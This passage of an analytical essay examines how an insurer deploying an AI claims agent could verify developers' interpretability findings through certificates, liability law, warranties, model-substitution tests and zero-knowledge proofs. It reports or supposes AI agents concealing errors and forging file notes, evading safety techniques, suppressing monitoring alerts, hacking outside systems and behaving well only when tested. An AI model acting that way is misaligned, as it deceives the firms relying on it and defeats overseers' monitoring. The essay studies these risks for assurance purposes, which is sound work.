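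This answers only part of Cotra's objection. Auditors have a mixed record even on planted faults, and natural ones may be harder to find. A narrow statement can also lose its qualifications as people pass it on, until the insurer's board hears only that the model is "certified". But narrow certificates would add to the published evidence that Cotra wants, since each would include numbers that other researchers could question. They would do harm mainly if regulators or buyers treated the first available method as the permanent standard.

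### What a usable certificate would state

The certificate that the insurer needs could fit on one page. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact model | The version number and a digital fingerprint of the weights; the certifier confirmed that this version answers the insurer's requests |
| Method | A probe for concealed errors, with its threshold, on 10,000 claims-handling sessions that the certifier chose |
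| Analyses run | Three scans, all passed; the developer did not use these probes in training |
| Error rates on planted faults | 6 of 20 faulty copies passed; 19 of 20 sound copies passed |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the developer changes the weights |
| Who paid | A pool of insurers, which drew the certifier by lot; no other certifier had examined the model |

The certifier could keep some technical details confidential, such as which layer the probe reads, as long as another auditor could obtain them to repeat the work.

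The certificate should give error rates as counts, because a percentage can hide how small the test was. The insurer's scan is worth acting on if fewer than about 63% of faulty models pass. If 6 of 20 faulty copies pass, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%, all below that limit. If 3 of 10 pass, the percentage is the same, but the true rate could be as high as 65%, which is above it. The certificate should also describe the planted faults. An insurer worried about invented price comparisons would learn little from a probe that had caught only models favouring a particular country.

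A fixed expiry date gives rough protection against changes to the model. If there were a 10% chance each month that the developer replaced the served model without telling anyone, the insurer's confidence that the version that passed was still in use would fall below the 45% it needs after about seven months. A duty to report changes would work better. AIUC recommends that assurance records list the events that call for a new assessment, such as a new model version, further training, different instructions or new tools. Instructions and tools matter because a vendor can change them without changing the weights.

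The insurer could see from the payment entry whether the certifier had reason to be lenient. The entry should also cover any certifier that the developer approached and dropped, since trying several certifiers has the same effect as running several scans and publishing the best. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

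Insurers could pay for the audit themselves through a trade association, although a bank using the same model could then read the certificate for free. If 50 insurers with half a million claims each split the cost of a $1 million audit, each would pay $20,000, or four cents per claim. Even a $5 million white-box audit would cost 20 cents per claim, compared with the $2 the developer charges. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than access to the model, which the developer can still refuse.

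## Would liability make the findings credible?

Liability could make a developer's findings credible without anyone having to inspect the model before the sale, because the developer would have to pay if somebody later showed that its findings were false. An insurer that cannot interpret a scan could still rely on the reported result, provided that lying would cost the developer more than it gained.

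### How a penalty turns talk into evidence

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats cheap talk and provable statements as two ends of one scale. A sender whose true quality is *t* and who claims to be *t′* loses *k·C(t′, t)*, where *k* sets how heavily lying is penalized. In the simplest case, the loss is smallest when the claim is true, and each further step from the truth adds more to the loss than the last. When *k* is 0, claims are cheap talk, and as *k* grows without limit, senders come close to telling the truth. The loss may come from audits that sometimes catch liars, from the work of falsifying records, or from a dislike of lying.

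Between the two extremes, almost every developer exaggerates. In the earlier example, a developer wanted the insurer to let the agent settle a share of claims 0.1 higher than the right share, and could credibly report only one of two ranges. Suppose a false figure now costs the developer four times the square of the exaggeration. The developer will then add about 0.025 (0.1 divided by 4) to most true figures, so if its agent can safely handle 0.4 of claims, it reports 0.425. The insurer expects this and subtracts 0.025. A developer that truthfully reported 0.4 would get a limit of only about 0.375, so even a developer with no wish to mislead has to exaggerate to get the right limit. But the insurer now learns a nearly exact number instead of a range.

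This breaks down at the top of the scale. Nobody can report more than 1, so all developers whose agents can handle more than about 0.96 of claims report 1, and the insurer can't tell them apart. Kartik et al. (2007) proved that if reports have no upper limit, even a tiny cost of lying can be enough for them to fully reveal the truth. But "our scan found no sign of concealment" is the best report a developer can make. A developer whose scan failed either admits this or makes that same report, so the penalty for lying has to outweigh the whole value of the sale. This is another reason for the insurer to ask for figures instead of a verdict.

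### How large the penalty has to be

A penalty, like the threat of lost business, deters a lie only when the developer would gain less from lying than the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. If that chance is 10%, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth less than $100,000. The insurer's account is worth $1 million a year to the developer, so the fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter a lie that secured this account alone. A false sentence in a public system card also reaches every customer. If 200 insurers of the same size relied on it, the developer would gain $200 million a year, and only a penalty above $2 billion would deter it.

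The penalty doesn't have to deter every developer, because with the insurer's scan, a reported pass is worth acting on as long as developers misreport fewer than half of the failed scans. But a fixed fine deters the developers with the least to gain from misreporting, and the undeterred ones are likely to be those that sell the most.

A higher chance of exposure can deter lying as well as a higher fine can. In the earlier example of five concealed errors a year, supervisors who re-examined 1% of files had at best a 4.9% chance of finding any of the errors, so the penalty would have to be about $20 million to deter a lie worth $1 million. If they re-examine 10% of files, the chance rises to 41%, and a penalty of about $2.4 million is enough.

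### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. The largest developers also may not misstate how they follow their own safety frameworks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that developers can meet the law's reporting duties in their system cards. The ban therefore covers the system cards in which Anthropic publishes its interpretability findings.

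Before passing the ban, legislators exempted statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. If a lie had a 10% chance of being exposed, the original maximum would have deterred lies worth up to $1 million, the amount the insurer's account brings in each year. The current maximum is small for a large developer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.286 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes.

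The good-faith exception is sensible because an honest developer's scan will miss some faulty models. But the statement must also be reasonable, and a developer that had never tested its scan on a model with a known fault might struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains a similar ban and exception. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, only the attorney general can enforce the ban. Both laws, like the Illinois one, define catastrophic risk by very large harms. A developer would probably break these laws by lying about severe hidden misalignment, but probably not by lying about how accurately its agents fill in claims files.

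### Unsupported claims and consumer protection

Older and broader laws against deceptive selling also cover AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025, it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was only 53% accurate on general writing, and its order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for such claims in future. Under the reasonable-basis rule, a developer that claims its model passed a scan it never ran can't defend the claim by arguing that nobody has found a fault.

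In 2024, Texas's attorney general settled a case closer to the insurer's. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records, and advertised a rate of "severe hallucinations" below one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain what its accuracy figures meant and how it calculated them. Its customers were businesses, and the disputed error rate was too low for any one of them to check easily.

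In the largest current case, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November after its agents hacked Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is true, at most a third of the incidents were on the public record, and the rest came out only through a state investigation.

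According to Xinhua, the penalty sought is $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each undisclosed incident once, the total would be about $270,000. If it counted each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties, also calculated per violation, against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. A law with a small penalty per violation can therefore deter more than a law with a single $1 million fine.

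### Anthropic's prospectus

Investors have more power than customers to sue over false statements. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, anyone who buys shares issued under a registration statement can sue the company if the document contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake of fact. For an opinion, investors must show that the company did not believe it or made it misleading by leaving out facts.

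Anthropic published its S-1 registration statement on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage that bears directly on interpretability, in which Anthropic states that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviours, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" matter because American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

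The State of AI, an online publication, argues that danger was "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until the company had to describe it under legal liability. This is half right, because a false reassurance in a prospectus could be very expensive, but a warning costs little and leaving one out could bring a lawsuit. Companies therefore warn of remote dangers as well as likely ones, and Anthropic's list of risks runs to about 90 pages. Such a warning should do little to raise the insurer's estimate of the chance of a fault. Warnings can also understate the danger, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the company plays it down "quite a lot".

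The insurer can still use the document to question a salesperson who promises that Anthropic can reliably measure its models' honesty. It can ask why the company told investors that this ability may decline, and whether the company will put the promise in the contract. But the insurer can't sue under section 11 because a claims agent performs badly. It could sue only as a shareholder, for the fall in value of its Anthropic shares.

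### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can seek compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. They can also seek it from the maker of a defective component, which could include the developer of a model inside a claims agent. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

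The rules on evidence could force developers to disclose interpretability findings. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer ordered to disclose a failed scan would have to produce it or face the presumption of a defect.

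However, the directive compensates people, not companies. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data that is not used exclusively for work. If an agent falsely recorded that an electrician had checked the wiring in a burnt house, and the owner was then injured, she might have a claim, but the insurer would have none for the money it overpaid on other files. An insurer that built the agent for its own use might count as the manufacturer and have to pay her.

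| Law | What it penalises or compensates | Who can sue | Can the insurer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | State attorneys general | No |
| FTC Act | Deceptive or unsupported claims | The FTC | It can only complain to the FTC |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Public prosecutors, and private parties that lost money | Perhaps, to recover what it paid |
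| Securities Act, section 11 | Falsehoods and omissions in a registration statement | Buyers of the shares | Only as an investor |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Physical harm and private losses from defective products | Injured people, or whoever takes over their claims | Only if it takes over a policyholder's claim |
| Contract and misrepresentation law | Broken promises, and false statements that led to the contract | The other party to the contract | Yes, within the contract's limits |

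### What developers promise in their contracts

The insurer's best legal protection is therefore its own contract, and standard contracts provide little. The business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 resembled those for ordinary software. The developers supplied their models largely "as is" and generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. They also promised to defend customers against certain claims that the service infringed intellectual property. OpenAI promised that its service would materially match its documentation, but a customer would have to persuade a court that a finding in a system card was part of that documentation. Large customers can negotiate better terms, which usually stay confidential.

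Many commercial contracts also state that they contain the whole agreement, which makes it harder for the insurer to rely on a system card, a blog post or a salesperson's email. The insurer may still be able to sue for deliberate fraud, which many courts won't let a contract excuse, but it would have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false.

Developers will accept some legal risk when customers demand it. In 2023, businesses feared copyright lawsuits over AI-generated text and images, so several developers agreed to cover the cost. Nobody has put similar pressure on developers over concealed errors.

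### A warranty as a signal

The insurer can learn something from a warranty that it can't learn from a system card. In the 1981 paper with the boxes of apples, Grossman also considers products whose faults appear only after the sale. Promising to pay for failures costs a seller more if its product fails more often, so buyers have reason to be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover.

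The developer knows whether its model passed the scan, even if it doesn't know for certain whether the model is faulty. Suppose it promises to pay the insurer $10 million if the agent is shown to conceal errors. During the contract, the insurer has a 30% chance of successfully claiming on a faulty model and a 2% chance of mistakenly doing so on a sound one. Of the models that pass the scan, 7.3% are faulty, so the warranty costs their developers about $405,000 on average. Of those that fail, 78% are faulty, and the average cost is about $2.4 million. The sale brings in $1 million, so only a developer whose model passed will offer the warranty, and the insurer can infer the scan result from whether the developer offers it.

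Any payment between about $4.2 million and $24.7 million would separate the two groups. A standard liability cap would prevent this. If the developer can't owe more than a year's fees, or $1 million, a failed scan raises its expected cost to only about $238,000, and it still makes money. Every developer could then offer the warranty, so the insurer would learn nothing from it.

### A draft warranty

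An interpretability finding could support a warranty like this one, whose figures are invented:

> 1. The model that answers your requests has the digital fingerprint listed in the schedule. We will tell you before we change it.
> 2. We ran three scans for concealed errors on this model. The schedule gives every result, and shows how many planted faults each scan caught.
> 3. Our main scan flagged 12 of 10,000 claims-handling sessions. If an auditor we both accept repeats it on 10,000 similar sessions, it will flag no more than 30.
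> 4. If you check 5,000 of your own files, chosen at random, you will find no more than two in which the agent claims to have done something the logs show it did not do.
> 5. If any of these statements is false, we will pay you $10 million, whether or not we knew. The general limit on our liability does not apply.
> 6. This warranty lasts six months. It ends earlier if you change the agent's instructions or tools without our agreement.

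The third promise allows for some bad luck on the developer's part. A count of 12 is barely consistent with a true rate of 20 in 10,000, and at that rate a repeat would flag more than 30 sessions only about 1% of the time. A developer that made up the 12 when the real count was 300 would almost certainly have to pay.

The fourth promise matters because the insurer loses money from what the agent does, not from its activations. If the agent made something up in one file out of 100, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 50 cases. Even if supervisors recognised only one in ten of them, they would have about an 88% chance of finding more than two. If the agent made something up in only one file out of 100,000, the sample would almost never reveal it. The insurer would then depend on the third promise, and therefore on the quality of the scan.

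The last promise protects the developer, because an insurer that could collect $10 million would have some reason to write instructions that lead the agent to write false notes. For example, it could require a price comparison in every file but give the agent no way to look up prices. A developer may reasonably want to approve the instructions, or refuse to cover an agent that a vendor has built around the developer's model.

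### Vague wording and honest mistakes

Developers can avoid liability by saying less, and those that write the rules they must follow have an obvious reason to word them vaguely. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over whether OpenAI's own safety framework required particular safeguards for that model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied and rejected the group's reading, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

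Interpretations are even harder to penalise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's list that includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic wrote that incidents where Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. People at Anthropic may well have believed the letter when they sent it. A law against lying does little to stop people from sincerely misreading a model's motives, and they have many chances to do so when they interpret interpretability findings.

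A warranty avoids both problems because it pays according to an auditor's count, whatever the developer believed. It also helps when a fault is hard to trace to a false finding. To win a misrepresentation case, the insurer would have to show that the developer's statement was false when made, that the insurer relied on it, and that this reliance caused the loss. A concealed error in one file is not enough to prove any of this. Under the draft warranty, the insurer needs only the files, the logs and the auditor's count. A developer can still refuse to make specific promises, but the insurer can then give its vague statements little weight.

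### Losses larger than the developer can pay

Once a penalty is large enough to bankrupt a developer, increasing it adds no deterrence. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that after a catastrophe caused by AI, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover the harm. Liability is therefore a weak reason to believe a developer about risks on that scale.

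Bad claims files are a much smaller danger. If an agent concealed 5,000 errors a year at an average cost of $2,000, the insurer would lose $10 million. But other firms use the same model and would probably discover the fault at about the same time. If 1,000 of them each claimed $10 million under a warranty, the developer would owe $10 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so it could pay. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

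A start-up that sells an insurer a finished claims agent could not pay out on a large warranty. If it had $5 million, promising $10 million would cost it no more than promising $5 million, so it might gamble on a faulty model. The insurer could ask the model's developer to guarantee the warranty, or have the start-up set money aside. The start-up could also buy insurance to cover the warranty, but the warranty would then be evidence that the model passed its interpretability scan only if the premium depended on the result. If every vendor paid the same premium, one whose model failed the scan could offer the warranty as cheaply as one whose model passed.

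### Will developers stop looking?

Fear of lawsuits could also leave the insurer with less evidence than it has now. A developer that finds signs of concealment creates a document that a court may later read, and it can avoid this by never looking, which lets it truthfully state that it knows of no problem. California's suit gives developers some reason to worry, because Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites OpenAI's published research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. A lawyer at another company might well conclude that publishing such research is unwise.

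The same complaint also faults OpenAI for incidents it did not disclose, which gives developers a reason to publish more. Commenters on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* disagreed about which effect matters more. One pointed out that developers already have reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another thought that penalties for false statements do more good than harm as long as the law also requires developers to publish something detailed. That condition is only partly met for interpretability, because no law discussed here requires developers to publish white-box findings.

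Lawmakers could reduce the danger by imposing heavy penalties on developers that report clean scans they never ran, and no extra penalty on developers that report faults promptly and accurately. Those that report faults would still owe compensation for harm. American evidence law already offers a similar protection. If a company repairs a product after an accident, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove that the product was defective, because otherwise companies might hesitate to make repairs. But many courts don't extend this protection to the company's investigation of the accident, and an interpretability analysis looks more like an investigation than a repair.

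The insurer can write a similar rule into its own contract. Under that rule, a developer that reports a new fault within, say, ten days of finding it would refund that month's fees instead of paying the $10 million. If customers had even a 10% chance of discovering the fault themselves, staying silent would cost the developer $1 million on average, compared with about $83,000 for reporting it.

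## What can a deploying firm check for itself?

An insurer can run some checks itself, or pay a consultant to run them, rather than leave all the checking to auditors, certifiers and courts. Several of these checks need no help from the developer. The simplest checks address the fifth condition, that the served model is the one the researchers examined.

### Tests for a swapped model

An insurer that buys a ready-made claims agent often reaches the model through a vendor, which may itself go through a reseller. Either company could save money by sending claims to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and acknowledges that the motive may be harmless. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a company can also swap the model for only some requests, in which case no single reply reveals the swap.

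Statistical tests look for a swap across many replies. *KBF* (2026) describes one that uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint and compares a reseller's service with the developer's own. On 16 commercial services, it caught all 155 swaps that would have been profitable for a reseller and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where no model had been swapped. With only 16 such comparisons, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 17%. A cheaper model from the same family is a likely substitute, so *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests 16 models, including several each from families such as Claude and GPT.

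A swap is harder to catch when only some requests go to a different model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) diverted 30% of requests to a different model. For pairs of models that differed enough for their test to apply, it caught the diversion 85% of the time on average and raised false alarms 1.7% of the time.

A test can also flag innocent differences. When Zhang and colleagues compared companies that served the same model, their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs, because the companies had rounded the weights differently or used different low-level software. An insurer couldn't accuse anyone of fraud based on such a result, but it would still have a reason to ask questions, because a rounded copy isn't quite the model that the researchers scanned.

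*API-TAIL* deals with another innocent difference, a change in the settings that control how varied a model's replies are. It scores how unlikely the claimed model would be to write each reply. Changing the settings shifts all the scores in a batch together, while a substitute model produces some replies that stay unlikely at any setting. Calculating the scores requires the claimed model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold.

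All these tests need a reference to compare against. If the insurer uses the developer's service as the reference, as in *KBF*, it can catch a dishonest reseller but not a developer that scanned one version and sells another. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires a faithful copy of the model, so it suits open-weight models. For closed models, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a trusted auditor who holds secret test material but judges only from text that users can see. An auditor who had scanned the insurer's model could record the model's answers to secret questions on the day of the scan. The insurer could then mix those questions into its ordinary claims every month.

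Suppose, as before, that each month there is a 10% chance the developer replaces the model without telling anyone. After eight months, the insurer can be only 43% sure that it still has the version that passed, which is below the 45% it needs. If it runs a test with the detection rates that Zhang and colleagues report and gets a clean result, its confidence rises to 83%. But the developer is more likely to retrain the model slightly than to replace it with a different one. If the test catches only a fifth of such changes, a clean result raises the insurer's confidence to just 48%.

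### Secure hardware

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how companies serve AI models on chips that can certify what they are running. The model runs inside a protected part of the machine, and the hardware signs a certificate identifying the code running there. The customer compares the certificate with the published fingerprint of that code before sending a prompt. If the code will load only one set of weights, the certificate also identifies the model.

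Companies sell this mainly as a way to keep prompts private. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing such a service, and Anthropic has published a paper on the idea. An insurer has reason to like it, because it would protect claimants' medical and financial details and also help with the fifth condition.

Recent failures came from the software around the hardware. Phala, which offers this kind of service, had left a server in a developer's bypass mode, and an attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. Another provider, NEAR AI, had a flaw inside the protected area. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code through a control route that the company had never secured with a password. That route is for updating a model's weights, so a similar gap might let someone change the model after the hardware had signed its certificate.

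Few people are looking for such gaps. Miller knows of only one professional audit, done in 2025, of the software these providers use, and volunteers do most of the other reviewing. Four volunteer reviews, one of them Miller's own, missed a flaw in the encryption of a third service, Venice. An insurer that relies on a certificate is therefore also relying on a lot of software that has had little review.

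The developer also has physical access to the machine. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a summary by the IT firm noze, certification on Nvidia's H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A developer would be unlikely to take a chip apart to deceive one insurer, but it could have a motive to do so to deceive a regulator that could restrict its sales.

### How a proof can identify a model without revealing it

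A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a reply without anyone having to trust the hardware or see the weights. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe the main ingredients, which work roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that in practice only one exact set of weights can match.
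2. The insurer sends a prompt *x* and receives a reply *y*.
3. The developer's computer writes out the model's whole calculation, *C*, as a chain of additions and multiplications. Steps that don't fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, become lookups in a fixed table. The developer now has to prove that it holds secret weights *w* that match the fingerprint and give *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*.
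4. The computer encodes the record of the calculation as polynomials and commits to those as well, so it can't change them later.
5. A scrambling function turns these commitments into a few random-looking points. The developer has to reveal the polynomials' values there, masked so that they disclose nothing about the weights.
6. The insurer's computer checks that the values fit together and match the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply.

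Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials agree almost nowhere. Two whose highest power is one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the computer picks one point at random from a billion billion, a false record has at most one chance in a trillion of passing. The developer can't prepare for the check because the points depend on commitments it has already made.

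### FlashProve

Until recently, proving which model produced an output was far too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still described zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic and its academic partners tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second.

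The table combines figures from Constantin's article, Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

| Item | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Making the fingerprint | About 39 minutes, once for every 16 million or so requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
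| Computing time, compared with just running the model | About 72 times as much, or 94 times under the heaviest load |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes per request |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |

The last row rules out the insurer's agent for now, because the agent reads and writes about 210,000 tokens per claim. Attestable, a start-up working on the same problem, has a limit of about 16,000 tokens, according to noze.

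If the limit disappeared and the speed stayed the same, which is optimistic, a proof for one claim would take 32 minutes on one chip. At $3 an hour, that is about $1.60, on top of the $2 the developer charges. The insurer wouldn't need a proof for every claim. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has answered, so the insurer could wait until the end of the month and choose 300 claims at random. If the developer had sent 1% of claims to another model, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof for it. The 300 proofs would cost less than $500. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an existing system, IMMACULATE, that also proves only a random sample of requests.

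Part of FlashProve's security rests on computer-checked mathematics, but Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the formal version and the running code all match. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", and Sizov reports that neither it nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system. The insurer could ask for it in a contract, but no developer could provide it today. However, FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for the most capable models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

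*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation, in which the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's activations with each reply. The fingerprint can reveal a change in the model, prompt or numerical precision. But checking it requires running the model again to compare the activations, so only an auditor with the weights could check a closed model.

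### A proven calculation can still mislead

Developers could also use these proofs for test results. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how a developer can prove that a private model achieved a stated score on a dataset, so customers don't have to trust the developer's word.

The same should be possible for a probe, because its score, *w·h + b*, adds only a few thousand multiplications and additions to the model's own calculation. A developer could therefore prove that a particular probe, at a stated threshold, flagged 12 of 10,000 sessions on the weights with the published fingerprint. If someone adapted FlashProve for this, sessions of 1,024 tokens would take about 26 hours on one chip. The insurer would no longer need an outsider to rerun the calculation, which is the second condition. If the developer also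 proved that the same weights answered the insurer's requests, the finding would meet the fifth condition.

The proof shows only that the computer ran the calculation correctly, not that the probe detects concealment. A developer could build a probe out of random numbers, run it on every session and prove that it flagged almost nothing. For the third condition, the insurer would still need to know how often the probe catches planted faults. The proof also wouldn't reveal other scans that the model failed, so the insurer couldn't tell whether the fourth condition was met unless the developer had to commit to its full list of scans in advance.

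Methods that describe activations in English show most clearly the difference between proving that a method produced a result and proving that the result is true. In the browser-game case, a developer could prove that the describing model, given those activations, wrote that the model "never actually ran it in the session". But the describing model sometimes invents details, and the proof would be just as valid if this detail were invented.

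Scaramuzza and colleagues make a similarly limited claim for their system, which they designed for auditing models such as those used for financial risk. The system gives auditors proofs of well-defined statements about a model, and the auditors then judge whether the model complies with the rules. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs make sense mainly for individual checks that an auditor requests, and that less demanding methods may be enough for continuous checking.

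### Open-weight models

An insurer that wants to examine its agent's internals can choose an open-weight model. The best of these are now only a few months behind the best closed models. An insurer may well take longer than that to approve a new claims system, so that gap alone is a weak reason to prefer a closed model.

If the insurer runs the weights on its own machines, it knows that the model it examines is the model that settles its claims (the fifth condition). It also knows which analyses it ran (the fourth), and anyone else can repeat them (the second). A closed developer would struggle to meet all three conditions. The insurer can also retrain the model to remove a fault, but it would then have to scan the new version.

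Few insurers have the skills for this work. A consultant would need claims sessions in which someone already knows whether the agent concealed an error, some for fitting a probe and others for setting its threshold. She would also have to train faulty copies of the model and see how many the probe detects. If none of Anthropic's released describing models worked with the insurer's model, she would have to train a pair herself. If the project cost $500,000 a year, an insurer with half a million claims a year would pay $1 per claim, plus the cost of the machines.

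This removes the developer's bias from the insurer's evidence, but not the errors in the method. The detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested were excellent at catching the kind of lie they were trained on and poor at catching others. An honest consultant's scan can have the same weakness. Suppose it passes 30% of the faulty copies she trained but would pass 80% of naturally faulty models. From her own tests, she would calculate that a model that passes has a 7.3% chance of a fault. The actual chance would be 17.4%, so the insurer should not deploy the model.

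The insurer's own staff may also want a particular result. A manager who has promised the board a working claims agent by spring has a reason to ask for another scan if the agent fails the first, and to present only the one it passed. Selecting results this way makes a misleading pass more likely, just as it does when a developer selects them. The board should therefore see every result, and the consultant's fee should not depend on the outcome.

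Developers of open-weight models seldom make promises about them, and the insurer may have no seller to sue if the agent forges a note. In choosing between an open-weight and a closed model, the insurer is therefore partly choosing between evidence it can produce itself and a warranty like the one described earlier, if a closed developer would agree to it.

### What bank supervisors expect

Most insurers will probably deploy a closed model and test it on their own claims. Banks have long done much the same with models bought from vendors. In 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. They told banks to apply the same principles to vendors' models as to their own, even when a vendor would not reveal the code.

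Under that guidance, a bank should get evidence from the vendor about the model's design, test results, limitations and assumptions. It then has to validate its own use of the model. Because it may not see the code, it may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing an input to see how the output changes) and benchmarking (comparing the output with another model's). It should keep comparing the model's results with what actually happens, and have a plan in case the vendor withdraws the model. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority added in 2023 that banks should satisfy themselves that a vendor's model has been validated to the standards they apply to their own.

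Insurers have their own, lighter rules. Under a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the American state regulators' body, they should look into the suppliers of their AI systems and, where appropriate, write audit rights into the contract.

The insurer could adapt all of these checks to its claims agent. It could raise a repair estimate by $100 and see whether the payment rises by the right amount, or run the same claims through a second developer's model and have adjusters study the disagreements. To look for concealment, it could switch off the tool that looks up local prices and see whether the agent still writes that it has compared prices. These tests are specific and repeatable, and they examine the served model. They meet every condition except the third, because a model that detects a test may behave well in it and still write false notes elsewhere.

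SR 11-7 did not have to deal with that problem, because a credit-scoring formula can't recognise a test. Its comparison of a model's outputs with real outcomes helps the insurer most. If supervisors re-examine real files, chosen at random after the agent has finished with them, the agent can't tell while it works which files will be checked. The logs must come from a system that the agent can't alter.

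Sampling cannot rule out rare faults. If supervisors check 5,000 files and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as six in 10,000, or 300 concealed errors a year. If they recognise only half of the errors in the files they check, there could be 600, which at $2,000 each would cost the insurer $1.2 million a year. An insurer might accept that loss in return for much cheaper claims handling.

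### "The Open-Box Fallacy"

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that checks of this kind should decide whether a firm deploys an AI system, and that findings about its internals should only support them. They accept that such findings can expose faults that tests miss, but think it is a fallacy to make them the deciding condition. In their view, a firm doesn't need to understand a model if it can check the outputs independently, and understanding the model is not enough if nobody monitors it or can withdraw it.

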